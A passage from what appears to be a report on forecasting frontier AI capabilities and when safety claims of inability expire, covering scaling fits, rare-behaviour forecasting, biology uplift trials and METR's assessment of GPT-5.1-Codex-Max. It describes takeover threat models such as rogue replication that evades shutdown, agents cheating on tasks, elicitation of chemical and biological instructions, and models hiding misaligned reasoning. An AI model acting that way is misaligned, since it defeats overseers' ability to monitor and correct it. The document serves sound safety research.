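Ruan's method needs benchmark scores or compute figures for the model in question, and a future model has neither. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods to find a way to forecast the best score at a given date. Each method started from either training compute or release date. Two predicted the benchmark score directly from that input, using an S-shaped curve. The other four used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then predicted the benchmark score from that measure. The general measure was either Ruan's first dimension or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two models' answers.

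The backtest of the methods covered 38 models and six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. It sorted the models by release date, fitted each method to the earlier ones and predicted the next group. The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| General measure used | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
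| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First dimension | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date combined with the first dimension did best. The real forecast used release date and Elo instead, because almost every leading model has a rating but many lack benchmark scores. The backtest supports this choice only weakly, because some of its test periods lasted just two months, while the forecast had to reach almost a year ahead.

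They then made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The low forecast used 17 models in a plain scaffold without special tuning, and the high forecast added the best public results. The low forecast was that models would solve 54% of the problems by January 2026, and the high forecast was 87%. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the forecasts were 55% and 66%.

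In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5. This was about six points below the high forecast, a good result for a prediction made in February, when the best scores were still in the low sixties. It was far above the low forecast, though Anthropic did not use the plain scaffold which that forecast assumed. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because they had not accounted for the gains from letting models reason for longer. The high forecast may have been too high because they assumed models could eventually solve every problem. If some problems are faulty, the ceiling is lower and the curve flattens earlier.

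The gap between the two forecasts matters more for an expiry date than the six points. The researchers expected models to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with strong elicitation and in January 2028 with the plain scaffold. The models and method were the same, so the difference of almost two years came only from how hard people had worked to get good results. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, a range that a developer could hardly plan safeguards around.

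### When every small model scores zero

Researchers have tried to get a signal from failing models by making the task easier for them. Snell and colleagues did this with fine-tuning. A model that performs at chance with only a few examples in its prompt may do better after training on hundreds or thousands. They found that performance starts to rise in weaker models after fine-tuning, and in still weaker ones with more training examples.

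They therefore fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, recorded where the rise began for each amount, and extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. They fitted the curve to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted start of the rise was close to the true one. To test how early the method works, they removed the strongest models from the fit. On two benchmarks, they could still predict the rise from models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which it begins, but on the other two they needed models trained with about half. If each new generation uses four times the compute of the last, the method gives at most one generation's warning.

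In a safety case, the fine-tuned model is evidence about the current model as well as helping with forecasts. If a developer can bring out a dangerous ability by fine-tuning today's model, anyone with the weights and suitable data can do the same, so the inability claim for that model may already be false. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an existing ability or helps to create it, but an attacker could use the ability in either case.

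Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give a model hints without changing it. The hint is either the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words masked. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger, and a stronger hint has much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers fit one curve to model size and hint strength together, then use it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no hint.

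Their best result comes from Delphi, a series of openly available models that differ mainly in scale. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, they predicted how a model with a thousand times as much compute would score on school-level maths problems. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary fit to the same small models was 13 points too low. The Delphi forecast used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word the weaker model writes. Across all the model families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

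The method's thousandfold reach is far better than the two- to fourfold reach of fine-tuning, but it needs correct worked solutions, which are hard to get for an attack that nobody has carried out. It also needs repeated training runs. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only the original run at most sizes instead of averaging over several, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, also warns that some runs differ substantially from others that started with different random numbers.

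The hint experiments covered maths and general knowledge questions, not agents or dangerous abilities. The researchers propose extending the method to agents by having the evaluator replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish it. For a cyberattack exercise, the evaluator could start the model inside a network that an expert had already entered. A weak model might then complete the last stage, which would give the forecaster a score above zero.

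### Compute spent on reinforcement learning

All these methods grew up around pretraining, and developers now also spend large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a power law fits this stage poorly and that an S-shaped curve is much more stable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the formula and puts the size of their study at over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip):

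R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C hours of training, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B describes how steep the curve is. The formula distinguishes training methods that raise the ceiling from those that only reach it sooner.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. For example, two hypothetical runs both start at 20% with B = 1, but the first has a ceiling of 60% and M = 10,000 hours, and the second has a ceiling of 90% and M = 18,400 hours. Both are at about 24% after 1,000 hours and about 27% after 2,000 hours, when the difference between them is too small for any realistic measurement to detect. After 100,000 hours, the first is at 56% and the second at 79%.

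*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) confirms that this is a practical problem. Most runs with limited compute end long before the curve levels off, and some researchers fit a straight line in the logarithm of compute instead. Both fitted the observed data very well. Extrapolation up to twice the compute was highly reliable for maths but varied more for coding and planning, which are closer to what an autonomous attacker would need. Khatri and colleagues measured success on problems like those used in training, so their curves are weak evidence about abilities the models weren't trained for.

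### A claim that expires through use

A forecaster can also keep the model fixed and extrapolate over the number of times people use it. Evaluators may try a few thousand queries before release, while users may send billions afterwards. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing at least one is only 0.1% in 1,000 test queries but 63% in a million queries.

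Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks when the test shows no failure at all. They don't just record whether a query produced a harmful answer. They estimate the probability that it would, either by calculating it from the model's output probabilities or by sampling many answers to the same query. Most queries have a tiny probability, and much of the risk comes from the few worst ones. The researchers found a regular pattern in how the worst probability, Q, grows with the number of queries n:

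−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

They fit the two constants to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the line. In this invented example, −ln Q halves with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | −ln Q | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who tests 1,000 queries once each will most likely see no harmful answer and could truthfully write "never observed" in the safety case. But 100,000 queries will include many risky ones, and at least one harmful answer is almost certain. If users send 10,000 queries a day, the claim lasts less than ten days, even though neither the model nor its users have become more capable.

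Jones and colleagues tried to get instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances out of Anthropic's Claude models. Using at most 1,000 test queries, they predicted the probability that the worst of up to 90,000 queries would produce such instructions, and were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also had some success with multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown.

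A factor of ten is a wide margin, but still much better than treating an unobserved failure as impossible. The larger weakness is that the test and deployment queries came from the same source. The researchers did not study attackers who change their approach when one fails, as real attackers do. They also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, far less than the increase from a small test to billions of uses. They suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, with real queries, to estimate how much longer the model can stay in use at low risk.

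These experiments mostly concern models that usually refuse to reveal something they know, rather than models that lack an ability. As with retries on METR's tasks, the same arithmetic applies to an inability claim only if the model has some chance of success on each attempt.

### What a developer can forecast and an outsider cannot

Before a large training run, a developer knows how much compute it will use and can train small models with the same method and data. Outsiders usually know neither the compute nor the method. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release dates because companies no longer publish training compute for most leading models. A date-based forecast assumes that the next model will be an ordinary step along the trend, whereas the developer knows if it has planned a step ten times as large.

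Pretraining data matter as much as compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining loss have matching abilities, even across different sizes and architectures, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. A developer can keep the data the same across its own series of small models, but outsiders have few such series to study. Of the five model families that van Adrichem and colleagues used, only Delphi was built for this kind of study, and they couldn't tell how much of their forecasting error came from irregularities in the other four.

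Developers also keep intermediate versions of a model, which they can fine-tune for a dangerous task while the main training run continues. They can examine the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that the mechanism behind an ability may sometimes form before the ability shows in behaviour. After release, developers have the record of real queries that Jones's method needs.

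An outside reviewer can't reconstruct any of this from public scores, but can ask for it. The most useful thing to request is a forecast written before the training run, along with the small-model results behind it, to compare with the finished model. OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4's coding score, and Ruan's group published forecasts for models that other companies had not yet released.

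## From a test score to a dangerous ability

Even a perfect forecast of a test score does not show how much harm a model with that score could do. Suppose a developer claims that its model could not help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer starts from a threat model, an account of who would do the harm and by which steps. This assumes that the steps cover the routes an attacker would really take, and that novices fail for lack of skill rather than money or equipment. The developer then chooses something it can test. It may choose a proxy task, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, which assumes that a model that does well on paper would also be useful at the bench. Or it may choose a precursor ability, which assumes that this ability will appear before the dangerous one, and early enough to give warning. Finally, the developer picks a score to represent the capability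 threshold, assuming that novices would start to succeed with help from a model that scores about that high.

The choice of which score counts as dangerous often has the least evidence behind it. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecasting post written soon after GPT-5's release, describes a trial in which Anthropic asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who didn't. Anthropic had set the danger level at five times, and nobody outside the company could tell where that number came from. The group without the model scored 25%, so reaching the danger level would have taken a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scale went beyond 100%. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable but said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards.

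The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how much more able one model is than another. A ten-point rise might reflect a trivial gain in ability in one part of the scale and an enormous gain in another. If that is right, a developer whose model scores 50 against a threshold of 60 does not know whether its margin is large or small. The time horizon does have a natural unit, minutes of software work, but *AI and Biological Risk* describes this measure as a very weak proxy for ability in biology.

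### How precursor tests fail

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, examine the precursor test most closely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. In their account, a developer that finds no precursor ability treats further scaling as safe until the next test. This assumes that a measurable precursor exists and that evaluators can detect it before the dangerous ability emerges. Both depend on a sufficient gap in difficulty between the two abilities. The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks mention such a buffer explicitly, and OpenAI's depends on one implicitly. Barnett and Thiergart illustrate three cases:

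- In the intended case, evaluators detect the precursor early, and the developer has safeguards in place before the dangerous ability appears.
- If tests are too infrequent, the gap turns out smaller than expected and the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled test.
- If there is no warning period, the dangerous ability appears without the expected precursor, or together with it because a third factor produced both.

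Infrequent testing can be put in numbers. At worst, the precursor appears the day after a test and evaluators find it only at the next one. If the gap is g doublings of the time horizon and the doubling time is D, the warning is early enough only when

g × D > time between tests + lead time

Suppose the gap is four doublings, tests run every six months and safeguards take nine months. The test interval and the safeguards then add up to 15 months. At METR's doubling time since 2023, 131 days, the gap lasts about 17 months, so the safeguards are ready in time. At the 89-day pace, the same gap lasts less than 12 months and the safeguards come too late. Monthly tests would fix this by cutting the total to 10 months.

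More frequent testing doesn't help if there is no warning period. Barnett and Thiergart's example of poor elicitation shows how that could happen. In the original results of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With better scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. If a developer had set a precursor alarm at 20% and the danger level at 60%, the new scaffolding would have taken the model past both at once. A trend fitted to scores from the old scaffolding would have given a date for reaching the danger level that was much too late.

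Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot reliably forecast the specific abilities of future systems. This seems too strong for test scores, since the advance forecasts by Ruan and colleagues and the high forecast by Pimpale and colleagues came close. But an inability claim requires a forecast of the dangerous ability itself, and there their objection is much harder to answer. Nobody can measure the gap between a precursor and an ability that no model has yet shown, so the size of the buffer is an informed guess. A forecaster can allow for this by giving some probability to a crossing without warning, but cannot derive that probability from the test data.

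A developer that gets no warning of a dangerous ability can still prevent misuse by discovering the ability in the finished model and not releasing the model, provided nobody steals the weights. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, might already have caused harm during training or internal use.

### What a simulated attack leaves out

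The jump from 5% to 71% happened in an exercise. METR openly lists how such exercises differ from real work, and Witkin quotes the list at length in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every task, so the tasks are less open-ended. No other agents take part. Few tasks require the solver to use a limited resource sparingly, and few penalise mistakes.

All of these differences matter for a cyberattack. The defenders of a real network react, and a failed attempt may alert them, so GPT-4 Turbo's 100% with repeated attempts is probably less relevant to a live target than its 71% with one. But an attacker with a copy of the target's software can practise on it in private and fail as often as necessary. The ability to find and exploit a flaw may therefore carry over to the real world fairly well, while the ability to move through a guarded network unnoticed carries over less well.

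An exercise can also understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart note that the tasks may be too narrow and that a less constrained setting may allow methods the evaluators never thought of. Forecasters don't know how large the error is in either direction, which is worse for them than a known bias.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

In biology, researchers have tested the same kind of ability both on paper and in a laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to carry out and troubleshoot laboratory methods. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The full version has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Human experts get only 21.1% of the text-only questions right.

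Models overtook the experts in 2025. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. The model did better than 94% of the experts in a direct comparison. A developer that had set the capability threshold at expert performance on this test would have had to give up its inability claim.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps a beginner in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a goal for each task but no protocol, and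 had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completion of three tasks that together model the essential path to producing a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model, chosen after the trial, to pool all the tasks. They estimated that the AI models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The table compares these results with those of the two tests on paper.

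| Test | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | o3 and expert virologists | 2.0 |
| Planning to acquire a weapon | People with and without Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 |
| Typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | Novices with and without models | 1.4 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |
| All three core laboratory tasks | Novices with and without models | 0.8 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |

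The ratios measure different things and come from different models and people, so they can only be compared roughly. Still, the models' advantage was clear on written tests and uncertain in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap partly to hands-on skills that no benchmark captures and partly to how people use the models. For DNA assembly, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups said YouTube helped them most, and those with models became less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping.

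The trial supports an inability claim less strongly than "no significant difference" suggests. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and the intervals allow for a 2.6-fold improvement. The result supports the claim for mid-2025 models if the threshold is a fivefold improvement, as in Anthropic's planning trial, but not if the threshold is a doubling.

There were also early signs of real help. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Step counts could become a useful indicator because they change before the completion rate does. But models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and a forecaster would need a second trial with newer ones to estimate the rate of change.

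### Short horizons inside the companies

Software development has a similar gap between tests and practice. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that horizons on real research work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. He puts the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside the companies at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. His benchmark estimates for the newest models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He bases these estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The 16-minute figure for OpenAI already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools.

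Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a gap this large. He argues, more seriously, that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon fell further behind METR's trend between June and October 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates by task length for March and October. The lower half of the table is a rough calculation from those rates. It uses the logistic curve from METR's method and places each band of task lengths at the geometric mean of its endpoints.

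| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend since 2023, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% values are fragile because they lie far outside the two bands, and the October value matches Naam's partly by luck, since he adjusted his. But the pattern suggests that how fast progress on real work looks depends heavily on the success rate chosen. One possible reason is that some requests are too vague for any model to complete. If 15% of tasks were like that, success could never exceed 85% at any length, and the 80% horizon would stay short however capable the model became. Naam tried to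 correct for this and says the correction changes little.

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from whose working time each figure uses. METR's task lengths are based on people new to the code, who are much slower than its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume experienced researchers, this difference alone could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of about three. Naam mentions the tenfold difference but doesn't think it explains enough. His benchmark figure is also projected from an index score, so an error in the conversion would change the size of the gap.

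Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI warned that changes in these choices may explain part of the agents' improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The success rate may rise because researchers learn which tasks suit an agent, or fall because they trust a better agent with harder tasks.

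Success rates also vary widely by type of work, and a single horizon for "real work" averages over these differences. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

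METR's results on the level of ability are largely compatible with Naam's. METR calls its tasks much cleaner than real work and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Models also did worse on the judgement tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. A likely reason, described in Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, was not surprised by the weakness and wants much more work on such tasks.

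A forecaster assessing an inability claim should therefore ask how quickly an attacker can check success. An attacker can quickly see whether an exploit works, so benchmark trends may be a fair guide to that part of a cyberattack. They may be a poorer guide to growing cells, where a novice may wait days to learn that something went wrong.

Naam's figures also concern agents working alone, whereas most misuse claims concern a person with a model's help. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal survey would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. METR found something similar at Anthropic, where staff attributed their faster research mainly to assistance from AI, not to autonomous work, according to its report as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An agent that rarely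 finishes a long task alone can still be very useful to someone who corrects it, and a threshold based on the length of task it can finish alone could miss this help completely.

### When the threshold matters more than the slope

*AI and Biological Risk* shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The post assumes that a model could help experts develop new biological weapons once it completes eight-hour tasks fairly reliably. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. With the post's doubling time of four months, the 50% horizon reaches eight hours in about April 2026. But the 80% horizon has historically been about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so defining "reliably" as 80% success moves the forecast eight months later, to December 2026.

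An error in the threshold moves the forecast date just as an error in the measured level does. If the threshold is off by a factor of four, the date moves by two doubling times, or 262 days at METR's pace since 2023. METR's interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, so the wait for a threshold two doublings away is between 214 and 322 days, a difference of 108 days. In this case, the uncertainty about the threshold affects the date more than twice as much as the uncertainty about the pace.

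The two doubts are equally large when the threshold is about five doublings away, or a little over two if the forecaster can't choose between doubling times of 89 and 207 days. A developer whose model is many doublings short of the threshold therefore has good reason to worry about the slope.

But the uncertainty can be much larger than a factor of four. Naam's 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 22 months at the pace since 2023. In biology, it isn't clear how to convert a test score into a novice's chance of success. More benchmark results would narrow the estimate of the slope but not the uncertainty about how scores translate into ability. For a threshold only one or two doublings away, a second laboratory trial with current models would improve the forecast more than those results would.

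## Calculating when a threshold will be crossed

A forecaster who has a trend and a threshold can calculate the crossing date in one line. If the time horizon is h today and doubles every D days, then after t days it will be

h(t) = h × 2^(t/D)

Setting this equal to the threshold H and solving for t gives the wait:

t = D × log₂(H/h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go, and D is how long each one takes.

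GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, is a useful example because METR published both a starting level for it and a higher level to compare it with. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The risk assessment used a level of 20 hours, for reasons explained below, which is 7.4 times as long, or 2.89 doublings. The table gives the wait from the measured horizon and from each end of its interval, at three doubling times. Two come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the third is the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found.

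| Starting level | Doublings to 20 hours | D = 89 days | D = 131 days | D = 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 4.00 | 356 days | 524 days | 828 days |
| 162 minutes | 2.89 | 257 days | 378 days | 598 days |
| 350 minutes | 1.78 | 158 days | 233 days | 368 days |

These nine dates, counted from the model's release, range from late April 2026 to February 2028. All of them come from applying the same formula to published numbers.

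### How the errors combine

The threshold is uncertain too, so three errors affect the date. If they are independent, they combine roughly as follows:

error in the date ≈ √(D² × (e_h² + e_H²) + n² × e_D²)

Here e_h and e_H are the errors in the starting level and the threshold, both counted in doublings. The error in the doubling time, e_D, is in days, and n is the number of doublings left. The next table applies the formula to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a doubling time of 131 days, assuming the threshold could be wrong by a factor of two either way. The last column shows the same errors for a much higher threshold, ten doublings away.

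| Error | 95% range | Effect at 2.89 doublings | Effect at 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 75–350 minutes | ±146 days | ±146 days |
| Threshold | half to double | ±131 days | ±131 days |
| Doubling time | 107–161 days | ±78 days | ±270 days |
| All three | | ±211 days | ±334 days |

Of the three errors, only the one in the doubling time grows with the distance to the threshold, because it recurs with every doubling. It is the smallest of the three for the nearer threshold and the largest for the distant one.

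These ranges are probably too narrow. The interval of 107 to 161 days comes from one fit, to models since 2023, and excludes the values from the other two fits. The errors in the level and the slope are also not independent, because the forecaster estimates both from the same tasks. METR notes that the uncertainties of its different measurements are highly correlated for this reason.

With the errors in the table, the crossing falls between May 2026 and July 2027, with December 2026 in the middle of the range. A developer that planned only for December would be unprepared in about half the cases, so it needs the whole distribution. The crossing has roughly a 3% chance of coming within six months of release, even though the central estimate is more than a year after release. The distribution also has a long tail on the late side. In the first table, the central wait of 378 days could be 220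 days shorter or 450 days longer, and progress could stall below the threshold.

A forecaster can get the same information by fixing the date and asking how high ability might be by then, because

P(crossing by day t) = P(h(t) ≥ H)

This form is easier to use in a safety case that lasts for a fixed period.

### Other shapes of curve

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If each one instead takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 131 days, the wait for 2.89 doublings falls from 378 days to about 344, a small change compared with the other errors. For ten doublings, it falls from 1,310 days to about 853, or 15 months less. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). After the February 2026 results, however, akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress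 Journal*, judged an accelerating exponential the best fit. According to a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. If so, forecasts for distant thresholds have to include several curves, though the choice of curve matters little for nearby ones.

Most benchmark scores can't double forever because they stop at 100%. The usual choice for them is an S-curve with a ceiling A. For a score p today and a threshold score P, the wait is

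t = [logit(P/A) − logit(p/A)] / k

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) and k is the growth rate. The logit turns the S-curve into a straight line, so the forecaster can extrapolate as before.

Suppose the best score on a hypothetical benchmark has risen from 20% to 40% in six months, and the danger level is 80%. If the score keeps doubling every six months, it will reach that level in six more months. If it follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, it will take 11 months. If 15% of the problems are faulty, so that the ceiling is 85%, it will take 16 months. With a ceiling of 75%, the score will never reach the danger level, and the forecast would imply that the inability claim never expires, only because the benchmark can't measure further improvement.

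Errors in the score also matter more near the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, misplacing the threshold by one percentage point moves the date by about a week if the threshold is 50%, but by almost six weeks if it is 95%.

METR does not fit an S-curve to time horizons, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. Small differences in the data would therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

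### METR's forecast for OpenAI

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the fullest public calculation of this kind. In a similar report on GPT-5 in August 2025, METR had concluded that further "incremental" development was very unlikely to be dangerous. It counted a step as incremental if it was no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 and brought no risky change in the model's design or in what it had access to. Between o3 and GPT-5, the time horizon on the original task suite rose from 94 to 138 minutes. That is 0.55 doublings, or two to four months of progress at the doubling times of 131 and 207 days.

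METR later acknowledged that the definition was circular. Nobody could tell whether a new model was covered until they had measured it, and by then they no longer needed a forecast. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the evaluators switched to calendar time and tried to put an upper bound on what OpenAI could develop in the next six months, whether or not it released the result.

The assessment covered two threat models, which METR regards as precursors of an AI takeover:

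- In AI R&D automation, AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or cause an explosive rise in ability in some other way.
- In rogue replication, AI systems obtain and keep the resources they need to run independently of humans, and evade attempts to shut them down.

It left out misuse, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion. It also mostly left out sabotage inside an AI company, which the GPT-5 report had covered, because the evaluators had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to include.

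The first step was to check whether the new model was on trend. Its horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes lay between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time, and within the 95% intervals of both. The model was therefore no surprise, but the result didn't help decide between the two paces either. METR then extrapolated in three steps:

1. It used a bootstrap, which repeats an analysis many times on randomly resampled data to see how much the answer varies. Each resample produced a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a starting level for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
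2. In each resample, it extended the line from that level at that rate. It started the line 60 days before the measurement, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, so that only one projection in forty was higher.

In terms of the formula, the second step is

h(t) = h × 2^((t + 60)/D)

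A resample with a starting level of 162 minutes and a doubling time of 207 days reaches about 5 hours 40 minutes by late April 2026. One with a starting level of 250 minutes and a doubling time of 131 days reaches about 13 hours 20 minutes. Because each resample produces its level and growth rate together, the bootstrap accounts for the correlation that the square-root formula ignores. The 60-day adjustment makes every crossing 60 days earlier and, at a doubling time of 131 days, raises the projected horizon on any given date by 37%. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything on the subject, and says that confidential information it received later made it more confident in the final bound.

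The 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. To reach that from 2 hours 42 minutes, the horizon would have to double roughly every three months, about as fast as in METR's steepest fit. The evaluators thought most other extrapolations of the same trend would stay below 20 hours, so they used 20 hours as the final bound.

The gap between 13 and 20 hours had to be wide enough to cover errors in the starting level that resampling misses. METR looked at failed runs and found seven broken or ambiguous tasks. Without them, the model's horizon was 3 hours 28 minutes, which raises the bound to about 17 hours if every projection rises in proportion. Also counting successful cheating as legitimate gave a horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes and a bound of about 26 hours. Few people would count cheating as ability, and METR considered even that result far from concerning. But the 95% interval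 for that horizon extended to 17.4 hours, so the current model's upper limit was already above the main projection for April.

The task suite could not have confirmed a 20-hour horizon. To find the longest horizon the suite could measure, METR built an imaginary agent that matched the best model on each task. The agent scored about 10 hours on the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic tasks, and picking the luckiest model each time raised both scores.

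### Why 20 hours was not enough for either threat

The 20-hour figure is the highest level that the evaluators thought OpenAI might reach, and they argue that even this level would be too low to cause a catastrophe. The real capability threshold is somewhere above 20 hours, but METR does not say where. The date when a model crosses 20 hours is therefore the date when this argument stops applying, which may be long before models reach the real threshold.

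To judge what the level means, METR described tasks that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, or making language-model software that keeps working when hardware fails. A model at the bound would fail such tasks more than half the time. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long, or five hours, so it would fail more than one in five day-long tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two projects of over 20 hours, a stargazing planner and a text adventure game, as GPT-5 had.

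How much AI can speed up AI research depends on how much human work is left. If people still spend a tenth of the original time checking the code, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold, even if the AI does everything else instantly. METR thinks reviewing, correcting and understanding AI code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time in at least some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore need nearly full automation with very little supervision, which is implausible for a model that fails so often. This is a good argument against a tenfold speed-up, but it doesn't rule out a threefold or fourfold one, which could already shorten the doubling time that the forecast relies on.

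Rogue replication would require the model to work reliably while people such as fraud investigators and the police try to stop it. METR expects this to involve much more complex operations than its coding tasks, with far fewer mistakes.

Both arguments assume that models do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and there was good evidence for this in 2025. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a party. In an early 2025 METR study, experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI tools, although the models already had horizons of about an hour. But the conclusion is about stronger models, with horizons up to 20 times as long.

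The 20-hour figure is also uncertain. METR estimated the lengths of these example tasks without timing anyone. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled 20 hours could well take a programmer five hours or 80.

### What the forecast took on trust

Several premises were things that only OpenAI could know. METR sent the company a checklist and relied on these answers:

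- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its reasoning traces (the text a model writes while it works on a problem).
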